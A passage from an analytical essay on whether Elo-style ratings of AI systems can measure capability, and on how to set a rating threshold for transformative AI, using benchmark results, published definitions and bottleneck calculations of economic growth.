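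The human factor describes differences between people, and the AI factor describes differences between AI models. We can't infer from either whether one number can also capture the difference between a person and a model. Results from the Remote Labor Index and GDPval-AA suggest that it can't, because the two benchmarks rank the AI models in the same order but place the human professional at very different points relative to them. A single rating might therefore be adequate for comparing AI systems with one another but misleading for comparing them with people.

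### What a point is worth

Even if a rating passed all these tests, we might still not know what the distance between two ratings means. Lewis argues that measures of AI capability can reliably rank systems, at least roughly, but can't reliably measure how far apart they are. If one person gets six questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better.

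The formula that converts scores into abilities sets the distances between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same improvement as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would give different distances. Lewis finds that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the data provide little evidence of how far apart the models are.

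His second argument is that performance on questions isn't the same as the ability we care about. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be useless, and most of its value may come from the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts could already change the world. The same gain in score can therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on the task and the starting score.

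Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis thinks treating hours as units of capability leads to absurd conclusions. The horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so that improvement would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. He also has a different explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many of the benchmarks released from then on test reasoning, and their scores rise about one and a half times as steeply with ability as scores on older benchmarks. New models that specialise in reasoning might seem to improve faster partly because the tests had changed. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

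The best reply is that Elo points have a fixed meaning if the rating passes the earlier tests. Within its pool of systems and tasks, a given rating gap means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. Unlike a score out of ten, the gap therefore gives a definite forecast that anyone can check.

Lewis accepts this for winning odds. His objection is that they don't measure value outside the contest.

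Even when the odds are exact, the same Elo gap can be worth very different amounts. Suppose a laboratory's AI system finds a working drug in 1% of its attempts, and a better one does so in 2%. Suppose also that a delivery robot succeeds on 98% of its trips, and a better one succeeds on 99%. Both improvements equal 122 Elo points. Over a thousand attempts, the better AI system finds ten more drugs, while the better robot prevents ten failed deliveries.

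The choice of units also affects forecasts. Suppose the best system's rating was 1000 two years ago, 1100 last year and 1200 now, and we want to know when it will reach 1400. If the rating keeps rising by 100 a year, it will take two years. Over the same period, the best system's odds of beating an opponent rated 1000 have risen from 1 to 1.8 to 3.2, and a rating of 1400 means odds of 10. If the odds keep rising by the latest year's amount, reaching 10 will take about five years. Both calculations use the same results, and we could use either scale to tell whether a system had reached the target, but the forecast date depends on which scale we extrapolate.

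The definition of an Elo rating doesn't determine which scale will keep giving a straight trend line. A forecaster has to learn that by checking which scale would have given better forecasts in the past. Publishing what each rating implies for particular tasks would also help. Epoch AI does something similar by converting values on its index back into expected scores on each benchmark.

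## Setting a threshold for transformative AI

A forecaster with a sound rating scale would still have to choose R*, the rating at which a system counts as transformative. The usual definitions of transformative AI don't provide R* because they describe effects on the world, while a rating measures a system's capabilities. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* similarly distinguishes this term, which refers to effects, from "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which refer to capabilities.

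### Definitions by effect

Karnofsky thought that his comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system meets it in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly human cost.
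- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon.

The condition about jobs and wages tests ability, so someone could check it before the economy changed. Karnofsky thought a system that met his detailed definition would "quite likely" cause the transition, but he noted that neither of his two definitions strictly implies the other. He also wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could start a new industrial revolution even if it were useless at most jobs and therefore had a low average rating across the economy.

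Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, because growth in gross world product rose by about that much between the period before 1700 (about 0.1% a year) and the period after 1850 (about 1%). Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives the resulting rate as about 20% to 30% a year. At 20%, the economy would more than double in four years. Doubling now takes about 25 years, according to Cotra in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

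In her definition, she assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, and in Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* she speaks of systems "capable of causing" the acceleration. A system that every government banned could therefore qualify, and economists could not identify it from growth statistics alone. If growth rose tenfold, they would still have to decide whether software had caused it or was only one of several necessary inputs.

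Such a high bar also affects how to judge Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. A defender could answer that most economists doubt even 6% annual growth this century, and that 2050 is still a reasonable median for growth of 20% to 30%. The two sides could expect similar AI systems and disagree only about their economic effects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* doubts that growth can run far above the roughly 3% that advanced economies already struggle to sustain, but still expects AI to speed up science and make the future look radically different. If so, AI could radically change the world without ever meeting Cotra's definition.

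*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels of transformative AI instead of one. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has.

| Level | Potential change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
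| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to alter measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Only the top level matches what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Open Philanthropy published a note explaining how much larger the change he had in mind is than the "4th industrial revolution" that others talk about.

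A rating is least suited to the lowest level, narrowly transformative AI, because AI could cross that threshold in a year when no system's rating changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI could be narrowly transformative if governments used it more widely. Surveillance, for example, might permanently weaken people's ability to resist an authoritarian state, but that depends more on politics than on technology.

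### Definitions by ability

In *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed "Levels of AGI" based on how a system compares with people. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for written English means people who are literate and fluent in the language.

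To convert a percentile into a rating, we need to know how much ratings vary among skilled adults. For the last column of this table, we assume a bell curve centred on 1000 with a standard deviation of 300 points. Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured the spread for real work.

| Level | Performance required | Rating in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Undefined |
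| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 1000 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 1384 |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 1698 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Above the best person |

In a field where skilled people differ half as much, the Expert level would start at 1192. So a single R* can't correspond to the same percentile in every field.

Morris and colleagues think a Competent AGI might bring rapid social change, but they leave such effects out of their definition of AGI. They argue that demonstrating an ability should be enough for a system to qualify, because law, ethics or public opinion can keep a capable system out of use. They also doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence, since creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price.

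A follow-up from DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), recommends a different human baseline: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who attempt the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. This is sensible for a test of general cognition. But most adults can't design an engagement ring in 3D, so an AI could easily beat the sample's median and still produce a ring that no client would accept.

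*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) also compares AI with a person, a "well-educated adult". It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, following a long-established theory of intelligence. Of two models that are now old, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

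Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap. A system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. They also say that their score does not directly predict automation. For that they define a separate concept, "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They think strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

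The definition closest to a threshold for real work comes from a survey of AI experts, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it by 2050.

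If we treat each task as a contest, winning 90% of them means a lead of 400 × log10(9), or 382 Elo points, over the 90th-percentile professional. Claude Fable 5 was 818 points above the human reference on the AI-judged version of GDPval. Taken at face value, this means it had already passed the threshold on those tasks, unless the 90th-percentile professional is more than 436 points above the reference. But the same model was 291 points below that benchmark's human reference on the Remote Labor Index, so a 382-point threshold means little unless it specifies which tasks count.

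### What a rating threshold would offer

The best argument for using a rating anyway is that a tester can rate a system in the month it is finished, while economic statistics arrive late. Anyone who wants to prepare for transformative AI needs to know about it before it transforms anything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, often raised productivity noticeably only after people had made many complementary inventions. Somebody who waited for growth of 20% would learn only several years into the process that transformative AI existed, or would never learn it if regulation had slowed its use.

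A rating would also give forecasters a fixed target. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a majority of the panel has to agree that AGI exists, so the forecasts are partly about what future panellists will think. If two forecasters agreed on a test and a threshold rating, they could later check who was right. They would also be predicting the same thing, which was hard to achieve in the 2021 debate about compute.

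This works only if the target stays fixed. Karnofsky tied his condition to the jobs of 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses performance in 2025. These dates matter because people stop paying for work that machines do cheaply. If testers drew a new sample of paid work every year, automated tasks would keep dropping out of it, and AI could take over one occupation after another while its measured share barely rose. Leaving writing projects out of the Remote Labor Index had this effect on a small scale.

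### An attempt to do without a rating

In *The Direct Approach*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate how much compute transformative AI requires by looking at how well a language model predicts human text, rather than by using ratings or counting the operations in a brain. Some of the model's prediction errors are unavoidable because people are unpredictable. The remaining error, called excess loss, measures how far the model's text still differs from human text, and it falls steadily as developers add compute.

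The excess loss determines how long a judge has to read before telling the two apart. For an ideal judge,

tokens needed ≈ ln(required odds) / excess loss per token

where a token is a word or part of a word. A judge who wants to be right at odds of 10 to 1 needs a total of ln(10), or 2.3, units of evidence. If the excess loss is 0.1, the judge needs about 23 tokens, roughly a sentence. For the model to pass as human over 10,000 tokens, a fairly short research paper, the excess has to fall to 0.00023. The argument is that a model whose papers nobody can tell from a scientist's could do much of what the scientist does. One can then extrapolate the trend in excess loss to find the compute this takes.

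The answer depends heavily on how quickly the excess falls with compute and how much worse human judges are than ideal ones. If ten times as much compute cuts the excess by 30%, roughly as published scaling laws imply, doubling the length of the text requires nearly 90 times the compute. If human judges need ten times as much text as ideal ones to reach the same confidence, the compute required falls by a factor of nearly 3 million.

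Somebody therefore still has to decide how long a text AI must be able to write convincingly to count as transformative. That length serves as the threshold in place of R*, much as the effective horizon did in Cotra's model, and the results vary similarly widely. The approach also has the weakness of any test that rewards resemblance, since a proof with one false step is worthless but almost as predictable as a correct one.

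Barnett treated the result as an upper bound, because imitating people is an inefficient way to train an AI to do useful work. His own estimate was around 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. That is roughly a thousand times less than the direct approach's central estimate. The method is most useful for estimating how much compute would be plenty, provided the trends continue.

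### What the rating leaves out

A chess rating is useful to a tournament organiser because only the quality of play matters. A rating for real-world performance leaves out several other things that an economy depends on.

Price is the most obvious factor that the rating leaves out. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project in the Remote Labor Index, then at its automation rate of 15.8% one acceptable project would cost $150 / 0.158, or about $949, excluding the cost of checking. The freelancers' average price was $632.60. A client who could guess which projects would succeed would pay much less, and prices for a given level of performance tend to fall, so Fable 5 could soon become cheaper than the freelancers without any change in its rating.

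The number of copies matters as much. Unlike Kasparov, an AI can be copied, and a company can run it on as many chips as it can buy. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* estimates that the compute used to train GPT-4 could run it on 300,000 tasks at once. The essay assumes that a hypothetical GPT-8 would have 10,000 times as many parameters and use 100 million times as much training compute. If the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to its parameters, and training takes the same time, the hardware used to train GPT-8 could run it on about 3 billion tasks at once. Two systems with the same rating could differ this much in how much work they do. Speed also affects how much work a system does, but a rating based only on the finished product doesn't measure it.

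Reliability affects the rating, but the average can hide how much. If a process has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a system that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete the process 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time. Both systems look nearly perfect on single steps. Whether failures are visible also matters. A missing file delays a client by a few minutes, but a hidden error in a building plan could cost far more than the plan was worth.

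A rating covers only the work in the test. If the test leaves out a necessary job, such as dealing with clients, even a very high rating doesn't show that AI can manage without people.

### The bottleneck calculation

How much difference the untested or unautomated work makes can be calculated for a simple economy. Say that each unit of output takes 100 hours of work, one hour on each of 100 tasks, and that no task can replace another. If AI takes over 90 tasks completely, each unit needs only ten human hours, and the same workforce can produce ten times as much. In general, if AI fully automates a share s of the work,

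greatest possible rise in output per worker = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of work automated | Output per worker rises at most |
|---|---|
| 15.8% | 1.19-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

The first row uses Fable 5's automation rate and assumes that the whole economy consists of projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. Output would see a one-time gain of 19%, about as much as seven years of growth at 2.5%. That is a large gain, but nowhere near an industrial revolution. At 90% automation, output rises tenfold. If that happened over ten years, growth would average 26% a year, within Cotra's range, and then stop unless automation continued.

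Even if AI became a thousand Elo points better at the automated tasks, the unautomated hours would still set the limit. A rating that averages over tasks can therefore keep rising while this limit stays the same.

The calculation favours AI by assuming that automated work costs nothing and is available in any quantity. It also assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. If they can't, output per person doesn't rise, because the tasks still done by people continue at their old pace.

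The automation rate also leaves out the time needed to check the AI's work. At a rate of 15.8%, a client who can't predict which attempts will succeed has to check all of them and have a person redo the failures. Using the AI then saves labour only if checking takes less than 15.8% of the time a person would have needed to do the work. For the average project in the index, which took 28.9 hours, that is about four and a half hours. The evaluators usually needed far less time to compare two AI deliverables, so the condition looks easy to meet for freelance design. It may be harder to meet for a legal opinion or a safety-critical program.

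### Three replies

#### Substitution

The assumption that tasks come in fixed proportions disadvantages AI the most. But when something becomes cheap, people use more of it in place of other things. If a company can get unlimited written instructions for almost nothing, it may manage with fewer training videos.

Economists often use a middle case, the Cobb–Douglas model, in which each kind of work keeps the same share of total spending. In this model, a hundredfold increase in the automated 15.8% multiplies output by 100^0.158, or about 2.1, even if no worker changes jobs. The limit with fixed proportions was 1.19, so the gain depends heavily on how easily one task can replace another. If automated work could replace every remaining task, the gain would have no limit.

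Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* analyses how extreme such parameters have to be before bottlenecks apply. It finds that standard growth models often predict explosive growth by default if AI can substitute for people on most or all tasks. The full paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), defines explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. It gives about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will happen this century, but cautions against much confidence because the models have never been tested under conditions like these. Heavy regulation is one thing that could prevent such growth.

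#### New tasks

People could also invent new kinds of work, as they have after earlier waves of automation. If only people can do the new work, it lowers s and adds to the bottleneck, although it presumably adds value too. If AI can learn it as quickly as people, s stays high. This is another reason to freeze the list of tasks for the threshold and keep a separate count for the current economy.

#### Automated research

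The third reply matters most for transformative AI. The table holds technology fixed, but AI systems may help automate whatever is left. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* accepts that an AI without a body can't do all the physical work that innovation requires, but answers that AI might design robots for this work and operate them remotely.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models production as a long list of necessary tasks that machines gradually learn to do. The cost of automation falls over time, and growth speeds up as a result. The bottleneck formula shows why this can happen. If the automated share of the work starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points every year, output per worker grows by 11% in the first year. It grows by 20% when the share goes from 40% to 50%, and doubles when the share goes from 80% to 90%. Each increase raises output by a larger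 percentage because fewer human hours remain. Under the same formula, keeping growth at 25% a year requires the human share of the work to shrink by a fifth every year.

This reply is less persuasive because research has bottlenecks too. Experiments take time, and a laboratory may have to wait for chips or regulators. But AI research may have relatively few bottlenecks, since much of it happens on computers. It also employs a tiny part of the workforce, so a system could automate most of it while its rating across the economy remained mediocre. A threshold on average performance could therefore miss such a system, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "Recursive AI" and think could lead to superintelligence.

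### Output and profit in 2026

AI can increase activity much more than it increases results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce numbers like these. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30% increase in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work:

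0.36 / 2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 1 / 1.3

The remaining 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing. This is only one possible explanation, and 180% is the top of the measured range. Developers may also be writing more code for each release, or code they later throw away. A bottleneck within programming doesn't explain the downloads as well. The downloads suggest that users had no great need for more software, or hadn't yet found the new software.

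AI's effect is even harder to see in company accounts. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Meanwhile, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months.

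The survey figure is a crude measure, because a company that gained a little last year and a lot this year gives the same answer both times. Profits can also understate the benefits to society, because competitors who all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers. The lack of change in the figure is still informative, since a technology about to multiply output should at some point affect the earnings of more than 37% of the companies in such a survey.

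This evidence does not refute the growth models, because their dramatic predictions are for an economy where AI does nearly everything. At an automation rate of 15.8%, the fixed-proportions formula allows a gain in output of at most 19%, and slow adoption or the effort of checking AI's work could easily hide most of that. But the evidence does undermine any simple rule for converting a gain in rating into a gain in output.

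### What the threshold has to specify

A usable threshold starts with a list of work fixed at a stated date and weighted by hours or wages. The list should include physical work and work with other people, or the threshold should be described as excluding them. The threshold also needs a defined human reference, preferably a second specialist who does the same projects under known limits of time and money. The system should have to reach the required level in every major category of work, as the Forecasting Research Institute requires, and not just on average, because one missing ability can hold up all the other work.

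Setting a level for each category makes testing expensive. Suppose the required success rate is 90% and the system's true rate is 92%. A tester needs about 1,300 projects per category to have an 80% chance of confirming that the system is above the required rate, with a 5% risk of passing a system that is exactly at it. The whole Remote Labor Index has 240 projects. A tester with a smaller budget has to accept a wide range of results that leave it unclear whether the system has passed.

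The cost limit should cover failed attempts, checking and repairs as well as the price of running the model. The threshold also has to include how many copies the available chips can run at that price, because a system that could replace any worker but only a thousand at a time would not transform the economy.

AI research needs its own threshold because AI could succeed there first, and that could change all the other numbers. Weapons and surveillance are poor candidates for a rating threshold because their effect depends so much on who uses them and what others allow.

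Whoever sets R* should also state what they predict will happen once a system reaches it. For example, they might predict that world output will grow by 20% or more in at least one of the ten years after a system passes at this price and scale, provided its use isn't banned. If growth stayed at 4% throughout those ten years, the threshold was too low. If growth reached 20% before any system had passed, either the threshold was too high or the test had left out the work that mattered.
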